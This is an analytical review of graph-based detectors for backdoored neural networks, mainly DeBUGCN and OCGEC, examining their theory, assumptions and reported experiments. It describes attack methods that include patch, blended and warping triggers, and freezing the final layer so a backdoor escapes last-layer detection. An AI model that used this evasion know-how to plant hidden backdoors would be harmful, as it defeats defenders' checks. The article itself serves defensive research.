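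Merging discards the identity of individual neurons. To be detectable, a trace that follows a particular path through several neurons must therefore affect either the features computed in the one layer of message passing before merging or the statistics of whole layers. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that their design becomes an ordinary graph metanetwork if nothing is merged, and a weight statistics baseline if there is no message passing and the statistics are fixed. This baseline is a detector that uses only summaries of each layer's weights, such as their mean and spread. Comparing a graph-based detector with it can show whether the graph contributes anything.

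### Which designs are graph convolutional networks

None of these detectors uses Kipf and Welling's layer in its original form. DeBUGCN uses GraphConv, which is the closest to it, OCGEC uses graph isomorphism networks, and the metanetworks update edges as well as nodes. Kipf and Welling tested a variant of their layer with separate matrices for a node's own features and those of its neighbours, which amounts to GraphConv with division by degree added. On their three citation datasets, this variant was 1.5 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the standard rule. That result is weak evidence about graphs of neural networks, where the edges have signed weights and the task is to classify whole graphs.

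The difference in names affects a claim of priority. In February 2025, Vartak and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, DeBUGCN was the first work to detect backdoors by representing neural networks as graphs and classifying them with GCNs. They do not cite OCGEC, which appeared in December 2023 and which Jiang and colleagues described more cautiously as one of the first projects of its kind to use graph neural networks. The DeBUGCN claim holds only if GraphConv, which DeBUGCN uses, counts as a GCN and the graph isomorphism network in OCGEC does not. Neither detector is a GCN in the strict sense, and if the term is broad enough to cover both, OCGEC came first. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues neither cite these two detectors nor include them in their comparisons.

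## What the approach assumes, and what theory supports

A graph-based detector gives useful verdicts only if five assumptions hold:

- The defender has the suspect network's weights. Someone who can only send inputs to an online service and read its outputs cannot build the graph.
- The defender has a model collection that resembles the networks to be judged.
- The backdoor leaves a trace in the layers that the graph encodes.
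- The detector can read this trace from the graph.
- The attacker does not adapt the backdoor to the detector. Vartak and colleagues concede that a strong attack designed against a known defence will almost always defeat it.

How similar the collection must be, and how much an adaptive attacker can achieve, are mostly questions for experiment. Theory is more relevant to the trace and to the detector's ability to read it. Vartak and colleagues give three theoretical reasons for optimism, which are broadly correct but support DeBUGCN less than they seem to. First, a network's graph and parameters together determine everything the network computes. Second, the order in which a network stores its neurons doesn't affect message passing. Third, message passing is closely related to the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a fast procedure for comparing graphs.

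### Reordering the hidden neurons

Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = V\,\sigma(Ux)$. Row $i$ of $U$ holds the weights into hidden neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $V$ holds the weights out of it. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the hidden neurons. If each neuron takes its connections along, the new weights are $PU$ and $VP^\top$, and the network computes

$$VP^\top\sigma(PUx) = VP^\top P\,\sigma(Ux) = V\,\sigma(Ux).$$

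The first step holds because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so the reordering can come before or after it. The second holds because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. The function is therefore unchanged. A layer of 512 neurons has more than $10^{1166}$ possible orders, and the order a network ends up with depends on its random starting weights.

This is a problem for a classifier that reads the weights as a single list. In the earlier example with three neurons and two outputs, the list is −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.4, 2.4, 0.5, and the suspicious weight of 2.4 is in fifth place. Swapping neurons 1 and 3 changes the list to 2.4, 0.5, 0.3, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2. A classifier that has learned to check only the fifth place would now miss the 2.4. To catch it, the classifier would have to learn the same pattern separately for every place where it can occur. Lim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which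 metanetworks performed much worse when they ignored this symmetry.

In the graph, the swap changes only the names of two nodes. Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights and $H$ the table of node features, with one row per node. A GraphConv layer computes $H' = \sigma(HW_1^\top + AHW_2^\top)$. If $P$ now reorders all the nodes of the graph, the features become $PH$ and the edge weights $PAP^\top$, and the layer gives

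$$\sigma\big(PHW_1^\top + PAP^\top PHW_2^\top\big) = P\,\sigma\big(HW_1^\top + AHW_2^\top\big) = PH'.$$

After each of the three layers, every node has the same features as it would without the reordering, but in a different row. Mean pooling ignores row order, so the pooled vector and the verdict are the same. This also requires the starting features to move with their nodes. They do in DeBUGCN's final-layer graph, because a node's degree and the mean, minimum, maximum, sum and histogram of its weights don't depend on the order of its edges.

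Lim and colleagues prove this for feedforward networks generally, including convolutional networks and networks with skip connections. A skip connection adds two layers channel by channel, so reordering the channels of one layer requires reordering those of the other in the same way. The permitted reorderings are the relabellings of the graph that preserve its edges and node types. The proof does not cover DeBUGCN's convolutional graphs, in which some edges merely follow the order in which the filters are stored.

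Invariance does not require a graph, because the mean and spread of a layer's weights also don't depend on the order of its neurons. This property is therefore a reason to prefer a graph to a flattened list, but not to a baseline that uses weight statistics. Lim and colleagues also prove that, for fully connected networks, a graph metanetwork can compute such statistics itself. It can in principle do at least as well as the baseline, but whether it does better in practice has to be tested.

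### The permutation test in DeBUGCN

Vartak and colleagues tested the invariance on their MNIST networks. In each network, they swapped 1,000 random pairs of neurons in the layer before the outputs, along with their outgoing weights. They then ran DeBUGCN on the final-layer graphs, using the version with 18 features per node.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 96.59% | 97.63% |
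| Permuted networks | 80.00% | 94.38% |

In theory, a fixed detector must give a permuted network the same score as the original, apart from tiny rounding differences, so test accuracy should have stayed at 97.63%. It fell to 94%, which the paper takes as evidence that the detector is robust to reordering. The drop amounts to about nine errors per run instead of four on the 160 test networks, and errors on the 640 training networks rise from about 22 to 128.

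Vartak and colleagues do not explain the gap or say whether they retrained the detector on the permuted networks, so any explanation is an inference. If they did retrain it, new random starting weights would have produced a somewhat different detector, which could account for the test accuracy of 94.38%. They list 16 other results on these networks, for various graphs and features, and 15 of them have a test accuracy between 94.63% and 98.38%, just above that figure. The exception, a version they call "linegraph", did little better than guessing, with 55% accuracy in training and 56% in testing. Retraining is less likely to explain the training result on the permuted networks, because the training accuracy of the other 15 was always between 93.7% and 96.9%.

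A programming error is another possibility. If the code moved the weights but kept node features computed from the old order, the features would no longer match the edges, and the detector would be processing a different graph rather than a relabelled version of the same one. It could still learn a good deal from the features, which would be consistent with accuracy that is lower but still high.

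Other training figures are odd too. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, DeBUGCN has a training accuracy of 84% and a test accuracy of 99.9%, although detectors usually do better on the examples they have learned from. The training figure may be an average that includes early training, when the detector was still poor. If so, the 80% might mean only that the detector learned more slowly.

Vartak and colleagues report no result for a flattened-weight classifier on the same permuted networks, so the experiment doesn't show how much the graph helped. Networks that start from different random weights already have their neurons in different orders, so a detector that couldn't handle different orders would probably have done badly on the original networks too.

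The invariance proof does not apply to a second set of networks, in which the trigger appears at a random position in each poisoned image, so that the backdoor may involve different neurons. Vartak and colleagues describe these networks as another form of permutation, but a network that responds to a trigger anywhere in the image computes a different function from one that responds only in the bottom right corner. Results on the second set are therefore evidence about a different kind of backdoor.

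### Negative weights

The Kipf-Welling rule works for citation links, which all have strength 1. The weights of a neural network can be negative, and this breaks the normalisation. Suppose a neuron has three edges with weights 0.4, −1.9 and 0.2. With the self-loop, its degree is

$$0.4 - 1.9 + 0.2 + 1 = -0.3.$$

The rule raises the degree to the power $-1/2$, which does not give a real number when the degree is −0.3. *Signed Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same problem for graphs with positive and negative edges in general.

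One neuron with a negative degree can make the result for the whole graph undefined. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv* raises each degree to the power $-1/2$ and replaces infinite results with zero, but it does not handle negative degrees. These produce the special value "not a number", as does any sum that includes it. After one layer the neuron's features are undefined, and so is the mean over all nodes. DGL, another graph neural network library, stops with an error if it finds a zero or negative edge weight under this normalisation.

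Degrees at or near zero also cause problems. If the middle weight is −1.6 instead of −1.9, the degree is exactly 0. PyTorch Geometric then sets the neuron's factor to zero, which stops it from exchanging features with its neighbours and erases its own. If the weight is −1.59, the degree is 0.01, and the self-loop multiplies the neuron's own features by 100.

Negative degrees can be common. Suppose the 512 weights into an output are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.13, so the degree is negative about 19% of the time, even with the self-loop. In a layer with ten such outputs, at least one has a negative degree about 88% of the time.

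To avoid this problem, *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs. Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016) recommends using the absolute values of the weights in the degree. In the first example this gives $0.4 + 1.9 + 0.2 + 1 = 3.5$, which has a real square root, and the messages keep their signs. DeBUGCN instead uses GraphConv, which does not divide by degree, so its sums grow with the number of edges. The final layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 incoming neurons, compared with 512 in a ResNet-18, so the same detector may produce much larger values for the ResNet-50.

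Some of the theory that Vartak and colleagues present also no longer applies after the change of layer. They introduce GCNs through spectral graph theory, from which Kipf and Welling derived their rule. That theory splits node features into smooth patterns, which vary little between neighbours, and rougher ones, and orders them by numbers called eigenvalues. With negative weights the eigenvalues can be negative, and *Signed Graph Neural Networks* points out that the ordering then loses its usual meaning. The spectral derivation therefore does not support a GraphConv classifier on signed weights. Kipf and Welling also note that their framework is limited to undirected graphs and does not naturally handle edges with several features, such as one carrying all 49 weights of a 7 × 7 kernel.

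### Networks with the same topology

Networks of one architecture all have the same connections, whereas graph classification often involves graphs whose connections differ, such as molecules with different bonds. The final layer of every CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 gives a graph with the same nodes and edges, whether or not the network has a backdoor, because even a weight close to zero gets an edge. The detector therefore has to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones by their weights and the node features computed from them. The topology determines which weights the detector combines.

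A collection with several architectures is a partial exception. Vartak and colleagues tested DeBUGCN on US government networks that include 433 ResNet-50s, 273 of them backdoored, and 319 DenseNet-121s, 144 of them backdoored. A detector that recognised only the architecture could label every ResNet backdoored and every DenseNet clean, and it would be right for 448 of the 752 networks, or 60%. Labelling every network backdoored would be right for 55%.

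Vartak and colleagues looked for signs of a backdoor directly in the final-layer weights. They used t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map with similar items close together. The clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s formed well-separated clusters, while the MNIST clusters overlapped somewhat. They also compared the weights of one clean and one backdoored network from each collection. In each comparison, one network had more extreme weights, but it was not always the backdoored one, and the pattern did not hold for every pair of networks.

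These plots support the assumption that the backdoors left a trace in the last layer of these networks, at least for CIFAR-10. They do not show that detecting this trace requires a graph, since t-SNE used only the weights. Other differences in how the researchers trained the two groups of networks could also have caused them to cluster separately.

### What message passing can distinguish

The Weisfeiler-Leman test can show that two graphs differ in more than the order of their nodes. Every node starts with a label. In each round, it gets a new label that depends on its old one and on the collection of its neighbours' labels. If the count of any label ever differs between the two graphs, they are different graphs; otherwise the test is inconclusive.

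Message passing follows the same steps with numbers instead of labels, and Kipf and Welling loosely describe their rule as a trainable version of the test. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* proves that no message-passing network can distinguish two graphs that the test cannot. *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) extends this limit to graphs with edge features, using a closely related version of the test.

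Two small final layers illustrate the limit. Each has four neurons and four outputs, and each neuron has a weight of 1 to the two outputs listed for it and 0 to the other two.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | A, B | A, B |
| Neuron 2 | B, C | A, B |
| Neuron 3 | C, D | C, D |
| Neuron 4 | D, A | C, D |

Outputs A and B are always equal in network 2, but in network 1 they differ whenever only neuron 2 is active. DeBUGCN would still give the two networks the same score, because every neuron and every output in both networks has two weights of 1 and two of 0. All neurons therefore start with the same features, as do all outputs, and they receive the same messages in every round. Giving each output its own label, as some graph metanetworks do, would distinguish these two networks, since network 2 has two neurons connected to both A and B and network 1 has only one.

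This example depends on exact ties, which are very unlikely among trained weights. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) found that the 1-WL test could identify almost all graphs in most of the standard datasets examined, and concluded that the test's limited expressiveness does not hold back performance in practice. Those datasets did not contain graphs of neural networks, but ties should be even rarer in such graphs because their weights are real-valued.

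A graph neural network can also fall short of the test. To match it, each layer must give different results for different collections of neighbours, and the pooling must do the same for different collections of nodes. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), a sum can achieve this if a suitable function first encodes each neighbour, but a plain sum cannot, and no encoding makes a mean or maximum sufficient. GraphConv uses a plain weighted sum, so if two neighbours both have a feature of 1, weights of 0.5 and 0 give the same message as weights of 0.3 and 0.2. DeBUGCN's minimum, maximum and histogram features preserve some of this information, but its mean pooling discards further information. OCGEC uses a layer designed to match the test, but it also then takes a mean over each layer's filters.

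Telling graphs apart is not enough for a detector, since almost any two trained networks have different weights and almost any summary of the weights can distinguish them. The detector also has to give similar scores to backdoored networks it has never seen, and the Weisfeiler-Leman results do not address this. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* explicitly leaves open how close together the learned features of different graphs are. Two graphs could have features that differ in theory but are too similar for a classifier to separate reliably.

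### Reach and layer markers

A more practical limit is how far information travels through the graph. Three layers of message passing are enough to cover DeBUGCN's final-layer graph, but not a graph of an entire ResNet-18, whose most distant nodes are 18 steps apart. Suppose a filter near the input responds to a yellow patch, and a chain of neurons carries this response to the target label. A three-layer detector can process short pieces of the chain, but no node receives information about all of it. Pooling combines the pieces only after averaging each with many others.

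More layers would extend the reach, but Kipf and Welling got the best results on their citation data with two or three, and training became difficult beyond seven without skip connections. Extra layers also need a lot of memory in a whole-network graph. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that some backdoor traces involve longer-range or hierarchical patterns, which would explain why their hierarchical detector did better than a version that processed only individual neurons and weights.

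More encouragingly, Lim and colleagues prove that a graph metanetwork can represent the complete calculation that a feedforward network performs on an input, so in principle it can compute the suspect network's response from its weights. The proof applies to computation graphs, which are much larger than parameter graphs for convolutional networks, although Lim and colleagues expect a similar result for parameter graphs. It also shows only that suitable settings of the metanetwork exist, and training on a few hundred labelled networks may not find them. Because the trigger is unknown, the detector would still need a way to choose which inputs to try.

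A detector for whole networks also needs markers that identify the layers. A chain of one input, one hidden ReLU neuron and one output, with a first weight of 2 and a second of −1, computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which is −2 for an input of 1. Swapping the weights gives $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is 0 for the same input. Without markers, the two chains are identical as undirected graphs. Graph metanetworks prevent this kind of confusion by giving the neurons within each hidden layer a shared label.

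The side flag has this role in DeBUGCN's final-layer graph. Vartak and colleagues report that leaving it out reduced accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, but the feature set without the flag gave the best test accuracy on two of their seven collections. This is unsurprising because that set includes the histogram counts, which add up to the number of edges at a node. In a ResNet-18, an output has 512 edges and an incoming neuron has 10, so the detector can tell the sides apart without the flag.

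DeBUGCN does not mark individual outputs, which may be an advantage for this task. Swapping the outputs for "stop" and "speed limit" changes what a network does, but not whether it has a backdoor. A detector that treats outputs alike cannot memorise which label the attackers in its training collection preferred.

### The last-layer argument

Vartak and colleagues argue that even if an attacker freezes or fine-tunes some layers, every classification decision must still pass through the last layer. The signals do pass through it, but the graph contains only that layer's weights, which a backdoor attack need not change.

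Suppose the last layer of a traffic sign classifier receives two features, one for stop signs and one for speed limits, and outputs the label with the larger feature. A stop sign produces the features (5, 0). An attacker freezes this layer and trains only the earlier layers, so that a stop sign with the trigger produces (0, 5) and is labeled a speed limit. The last layer and its graph are the same as in the clean network, so any detector that uses only this graph must classify both networks the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

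The experiment by Gu and colleagues with Swedish traffic signs comes close to this situation. The trigger still reduced accuracy after they retrained the network's last layers on clean images, so the backdoor in the earlier layers still affected decisions. Replacing the last layer is also common. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, most public vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, are fine-tuned from a few widely shared networks. Their own procedure for creating such models starts with a new, random last layer.

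Vartak and colleagues support their argument with VGG-16 networks, an older type of image classifier, which they fine-tuned from a version trained on other data. DeBUGCN did well on the CIFAR-10 collections that included these networks. But they inserted the backdoors during fine-tuning. Unless they froze the last layer, which they do not report, that layer was also trained on triggered images, so the result does not show how well DeBUGCN detects a backdoor confined to earlier layers.

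When the whole network learns from poisoned data, there is a reason to expect a trace in the last layer. With the usual training objective for classifiers, cross-entropy, one step of gradient descent on one image changes the weight from neuron $j$ to output $c$ by

$$\Delta w_{cj} = \eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,h_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h_j$ is the neuron's activation, and $p_c$ is the network's probability for label $c$. The value $y_c$ is 1 for the image's label in the training data and 0 for all others. For example, suppose an attacker adds a trigger to an image of a stop sign and labels the image "speed limit". The network gives "stop" a probability of 0.98 and "speed limit" 0.01, a neuron that responds to the trigger has an activation of 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The neuron's weight to "speed limit" rises by $0.1 \times 0.99 \times 2 = 0.198$, and its weight to "stop" falls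 by 0.196. Repeating such steps over many images could produce an unusually large weight, which DeBUGCN's features can capture.

The effect fades as the network learns the backdoor. If the earlier layers soon learn to turn the trigger into the features of an ordinary speed limit sign, the probability of "speed limit" approaches 1 and the changes to the last layer shrink towards zero. The strength of the trace therefore depends on how much of the backdoor each layer learns, which the formula does not determine.

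Some versions of DeBUGCN add the first convolutional layer to the graph, but this leaves a similar gap, because an attacker could freeze the first and last layers of a ResNet-50 and train a backdoor into the 48 in between. The claim that a network's graph determines everything it computes is true only if the graph contains all the parameters, and DeBUGCN's graphs leave most of them out.

A complete parameter graph includes every parameter, so if two networks with the same architecture respond differently to a trigger, their graphs must differ too. But two clean networks trained from different starting weights also differ in almost every parameter. The detector needs a pattern that backdoored networks share and clean ones lack, and including every parameter in the graph does not ensure that such a pattern exists.

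## Experiments on networks the researchers trained themselves

The simplest way to test whether backdoored networks share a recognisable pattern is to train networks with and without backdoors and see whether a detector can separate them. The researchers then know which networks have backdoors. But they also control the rest of the training, and may introduce other differences between the two groups that help the detector as much as the backdoor does. DeBUGCN and OCGEC both score highly in such experiments, but neither published description rules out a difference of this kind large enough to explain part of the score.

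### DeBUGCN's four collections

Vartak and colleagues built two collections of MNIST networks, each with 400 clean and 400 backdoored networks, and two collections of CIFAR-10 networks, each with 150 of each kind. The MNIST networks are small convolutional networks with the same design as those in the Neural Cleanse experiments. The CIFAR-10 networks are a mix of ResNet-18s and fine-tuned VGG-16s. The clean networks correctly classify about 99% of MNIST digits and 93% of CIFAR-10 images, and the backdoors have an attack success rate of about 99%.

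The trigger is a 4 × 4 pixel square, white on the digits and red on the photographs. It is always in the bottom right corner in the "static" collections and randomly placed in each image in the "dynamic" ones. The trigger goes on images of a single class, which all receive the same new label, so 0s are labeled as 9s and airplanes as trucks.

The paper reports 1,650 networks, but the four collections add up to 2,200. The totals agree if the static and dynamic collections for each dataset share their clean networks, since three groups of 400 and three groups of 150 make 1,650. In that case, the two collections would have half their networks in common and would not be independent tests.

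Vartak and colleagues used 80% of each collection to train the detector and 20% to test it, and averaged every result over at least five runs. They tried 15 versions of DeBUGCN on each collection, combining five sets of node features with three choices of graph: the final layer alone, or the final layer with either the flat or the 2D graph of the first convolutional layer. The table shows the spread of the 15 test accuracies. It leaves out the permuted networks and the failed "linegraph" version.

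| Collection | Test networks | Lowest | Median | Best | Training accuracy of the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, static | 160 | 94.63% | 96.88% | 98.38% | 96.69% |
| MNIST, dynamic | 160 | 98.75% | 99.50% | 99.90% | 99.22% |
| CIFAR-10, static | 60 | 79.00% | 98.33% | 99.67% | 88.42% |
| CIFAR-10, dynamic | 60 | 81.00% | 97.67% | 99.90% | 84.33% |

The training accuracies on CIFAR-10 are far below the test accuracies. If the training accuracies are averages over all of training, as suggested earlier, the smaller number of CIFAR-10 networks helps explain the gap. With 24 networks per training step, each pass takes 27 steps for the 640 MNIST networks but only 10 for the 240 CIFAR-10 networks. The detector would therefore be poorly trained for more of its 20 passes on CIFAR-10, which would lower the average.

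### How much the choice of version matters

The headline results are for the version with the highest test accuracy out of 15. This overstates what a user could expect, because a user has to pick a version before knowing how well it will do. Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing the version on a validation set, a third group of networks, before a single final test. Vartak and colleagues do not describe one. The overstatement seems limited on these collections, because the best version is 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points above the median one and most versions do well.

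Before the main experiments, Vartak and colleagues compared 240 combinations of learning rate, decay, batch size and number of passes, but they do not say which networks they used. If they included the test networks, the settings may suit those networks particularly well. Their account is also inconsistent, because the five decay values listed run from 0.001 to 0.5 but the winning combination has a decay of 0.7.

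Each CIFAR-10 test set has only 60 networks, so a single error lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and a detector that misclassifies 5% of all networks would still get all 60 right about 5% of the time. The 99.90% result on CIFAR-10 is also hard to reconstruct. Five runs on 60 networks give 300 classifications, so the average accuracy should be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. The other 29 CIFAR-10 test results fit this pattern, but 99.90% would require at least 16 runs with one error among them. It may be a misprint, or this version may have had more runs than the others.

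The paper is also inconsistent about which version achieved it. The summary of results lists the final layer combined with the flat convolutional graph, while the full results give 99.90% for the final layer alone and 97.33% for the flat combination. This discrepancy bears on the claim by Vartak and colleagues that the convolutional graphs raised accuracy on almost all datasets, which the full results don't establish. In those results, the best version with a convolutional graph is ahead of the best version without one by 0.25, 0.15 and 0.34 points on three collections, and 0.23 points behind on the fourth. The lead on static MNIST amounts to 13 errors instead of 15 in 800 verdicts. The versions with a convolutional graph also had ten chances to produce the best score, compared with five for the final layer alone.

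The choice of node features matters more, at least on CIFAR-10. The smallest set has five numbers per node: a constant, the side flag, and the mean, minimum and maximum weight. It reached 79% to 87% on the CIFAR-10 collections, while every other set reached at least 93%. On MNIST it was never more than 3.4 percentage points behind the best set with the same graph.

A likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 collections contain two architectures. The final layer of a VGG-16 normally has 4,096 incoming neurons, compared with 512 in a ResNet-18. All the larger feature sets contain this width, either as the node's degree or as the sum of histogram counts, but the smallest set does not give it directly. On CIFAR-10, the detector may therefore have learned, in part, to recognise the architecture and apply a different standard to each.

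That strategy is reasonable if each architecture makes up the same share of the clean networks as of the backdoored ones. Otherwise, the architecture would be a clue to whether a network is backdoored. Vartak and colleagues trained 300 ResNet-18s and 150 VGG-16s. Those totals are consistent with 100 ResNet-18s and 50 VGG-16s in each group of 150, but the researchers don't give the breakdown.

### One patch and one label change

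All the backdoored networks in a collection have the same patch and the same change of label. Those with the same architecture also share a training procedure, so they differ mainly in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and, in the dynamic collections, the positions of the patch. A test network is therefore very similar to networks in the detector's training set. High accuracy shows that DeBUGCN can recognise backdoored networks made by the same procedure as those it was trained on, but a defender has to recognise ones made by an unknown procedure.

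Changing a backdoor's source and target labels might make little difference, because DeBUGCN has no information about which output belongs to which label. A backdoor that turns 3s into 7s could leave a trace much like that of one that turns 0s into 9s. A larger, fainter or differently coloured trigger could leave a different trace. Vartak and colleagues do not report training the detector on a static collection and testing it on a dynamic one, which would have been an easy check. DeBUGCN was less accurate on networks from the TrojAI programme, which have more varied triggers.

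A more serious problem is how they poisoned the images. The BadNets attack leaves the original images in the training set, so the network still learns what an ordinary 0 looks like. Vartak and colleagues describe their MNIST trigger set as an altered version of the clean set, with the same 60,000 training images, in which they put the patch on all the 0s and labelled them 9. If they trained the backdoored networks on this set alone, none of the training images were labelled 0.

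This would leave a strong trace in the last layer whether or not the patch did anything. As explained earlier, one training step changes the weight from neuron $j$ to output $c$ by $\eta\,(y_c - p_c)\,h_j$. If no image has the label 0, $y_0$ is always zero, and the change for that output is

$$\Delta w_{0j} = -\eta\,p_0\,h_j .$$

The probability $p_0$ is positive and the activation $h_j$ cannot be negative after a ReLU, so each step either lowers the weights into output 0 or leaves them unchanged. In a clean network, images of 0s raise some of these weights. Output 9 would also receive about twice as many examples as any other output. DeBUGCN's node features include the mean, minimum and maximum weights of each output, so the detector could recognize the output with lowered weights without learning anything about triggers.

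A network trained in this way would also misread ordinary 0s, and its accuracy on clean digits would drop to about 90%. A user could notice this with an ordinary accuracy test, so the network would be a poor example of a backdoored one. Vartak and colleagues report the backdoored networks' attack success rate but not their accuracy on clean 0s or airplanes, which would show whether this happened. They may have mixed the trigger set with clean images without saying so, in which case the networks would not have this problem.

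Two of their other results are consistent with the detector reacting to a missing label. A randomly placed patch was no harder to detect than a fixed one, and was easier on MNIST. The patch's position would not matter to a detector that reacts to a neglected output. The clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks also form separate clusters on the t-SNE map, which suggests a large and regular difference in the final layer. However, a strong backdoor trace that does not depend on position could also produce both results.

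### Comparison methods and running times

The t-SNE map suggests that a much simpler detector might have worked. Vartak and colleagues do not report testing an ordinary classifier on the same 18 features, averaged over the nodes on each side of the graph. The difference between its accuracy and DeBUGCN's would measure what message passing adds.

The nearest substitute comes from earlier work by two of DeBUGCN's three authors, who built two detectors that don't use graphs. For the first, Hossain and Oates extracted features from a network's weights with independent vector analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, and passed them to an ordinary classifier (*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, 2022). Their later detector, TDTD, uses PARAFAC2, a tensor decomposition that summarises differently sized tables of numbers by a few common factors (*Advancing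 Security in AI Systems*, 2024). A random forest, decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier then uses the resulting 25 features per network to label each network as clean or backdoored.

Vartak and colleagues report that DeBUGCN was more accurate than TDTD and six other methods. They call the comparison with TDTD especially important because TDTD, like DeBUGCN, relies on weights alone. Three of the other methods, Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DLTND, search for triggers or similar changes to the input. ABS stimulates individual neurons and measures the effect on the outputs, and Activation Clustering groups the last layer's activations on sample images. The sixth is Universal Litmus Patterns.

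The comparison favours DeBUGCN. Its score on each dataset is the best of 15 versions, while Vartak and colleagues describe only one configuration for each other method whose settings they give. The attack may also be hard for trigger searches to detect. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that sends nearly all images to one label, but the attackers here trained the patch only on 0s or airplanes, so it may not affect other images. TDTD and DeBUGCN also use different features as well as different classifiers, so a lead over TDTD could come from DeBUGCN's histograms and other node features rather than from the graph.

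| Method | Running time on MNIST (seconds) |
|---|---|
| DeBUGCN | 321 |
| Activation Clustering | 612 |
| ABS | 1,634 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,702 |
| TABOR | 2,945 |
| DLTND | 3,189 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 3,292 |

On these figures, DeBUGCN took about half as long as the next fastest method and a fifth as long as Neural Cleanse. The list omits TDTD, which uses only 25 features and a decision tree and might well come closest to DeBUGCN in speed. Vartak and colleagues don't say exactly what they timed, but the 321 seconds almost certainly doesn't include training the 640 networks in the model collection, since that would allow only half a second for each. A defender who has no collection must add that training time. Neural Cleanse doesn't need a collection, so it could well be faster for checking a single network.

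### OCGEC on images, speech and text

OCGEC learns only from clean networks, so it avoids the problem of training and testing on the same backdoor. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four tasks: sorting German traffic signs into 43 classes, classifying CIFAR-10 images, recognizing ten spoken words from Google's Speech Commands recordings, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For each task they trained 2,048 small clean networks for the detector to learn from. Each test used 128 other clean networks and 128 backdoored ones.

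The backdoored networks came from four attacks. The patch attack adds a square of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels to images, or a random phrase of one or two words to text. The blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole input. The "jumbo" attack picks the trigger's shape, size and strength at random, and WaNet warps the input. In the first version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report poisoning between 5% and 50% of the training data, so the backdoors vary much more than DeBUGCN's.

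| Task | Patch | Blended | Jumbo | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9727 | 0.8819 | 0.9909 | 0.9961 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9336 | 0.8594 | 0.9842 | 1 |
| Speech | 0.9453 | 0.9141 | 0.9823 | 0.9650 |
| Film reviews | 0.9375 | – | 0.9297 | 1 |

Six of these 15 AUCs are above 0.98, the level claimed in the paper's abstract, and the average is 0.95. Blended triggers were the hardest to detect on every task that included them. WaNet was among the easiest, even though people have difficulty noticing its warping. In another test, the patch moved every label up by one instead of changing them all to a single target, and OCGEC had an AUC of 0.99 on traffic signs and 0.92 on CIFAR-10.

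Jiang and colleagues write that they applied only the patch attack to the film review task, because text consists of separate words, yet they also list results for jumbo and WaNet. They do not explain how WaNet's warping would apply to a sentence, so its perfect score on this task has no clear meaning.

Jiang and colleagues compared OCGEC with six other methods, and it had the highest AUC in 11 of the 15 cases. Another method did better on all three sets of blended triggers and on the film reviews with inserted phrases. The most similar competitor is the clean-only variant of Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which classifies networks by their outputs. Its AUC never exceeded 0.89 and was no better than guessing in several cases. This supports the idea that weights contain useful information that outputs on a few test inputs do not.

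The traffic sign figures for the other methods require caution, because three of them are identical to four decimals to results on handwritten digits in the original work on Meta Neural Trojan Detection. In both papers, Activation Clustering has an AUC of 0.7327 for patches and 0.7861 for blended triggers, and Spectral Signatures has 0.8436 in the test that moves every label up by one. Experiments on different datasets are very unlikely to agree this closely three times, so some of the digit results may have ended up in the traffic sign comparison by mistake. Jiang and colleagues do not comment on the match.

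OCGEC's own AUCs are also odd. Eight of the 13 below 1 are multiples of 1/256 after rounding, such as 220/256 for blended triggers on CIFAR-10. An AUC based on distances from the sphere's centre could take many more values, because 128 networks of each kind give 16,384 pairs to compare. Accuracy on 256 test networks is always a multiple of 1/256, so Jiang and colleagues may have calculated the AUC from the detector's yes-or-no verdicts, which would make it equal to the accuracy at the sphere's boundary. Alternatively, some tests may have used fewer networks than stated, since 16 of each kind would also give multiples of 1/256.

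### Six architectures

The networks in the main tests are much simpler than those people usually download, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 patch test with six larger architectures. For each architecture, they trained 200 clean networks for the detector and tested it on 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks.

| Architecture | AUC |
|---|---|
| WRN-22-6 | 0.9488 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.9296 |
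| MobileNet v2 | 0.9072 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.9024 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8752 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.8656 |

OCGEC still did well when trained on a tenth as many networks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method generalises to most architectures. This is true in that a user can train a new detector for each architecture, but the experiment does not test whether a detector trained on one architecture works on another.

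The gap between the best and worst architectures could be due to chance, since an AUC of about 0.9 measured on 25 networks of each kind has a standard error of nearly 0.05. The AUC was lower for the deeper ResNet and the deeper DenseNet than for the shallower ones, but two pairs with such wide margins of error are too few to establish that detection gets worse with depth.

### What the ablations suggest

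Jiang and colleagues ran an ablation to see how much OCGEC's masked autoencoder contributes. They replaced it with four other ways of summarising a network and kept the one-class classifier. All the tests used the patch attack.

| Summary of the network | CIFAR-10 | Speech | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less |
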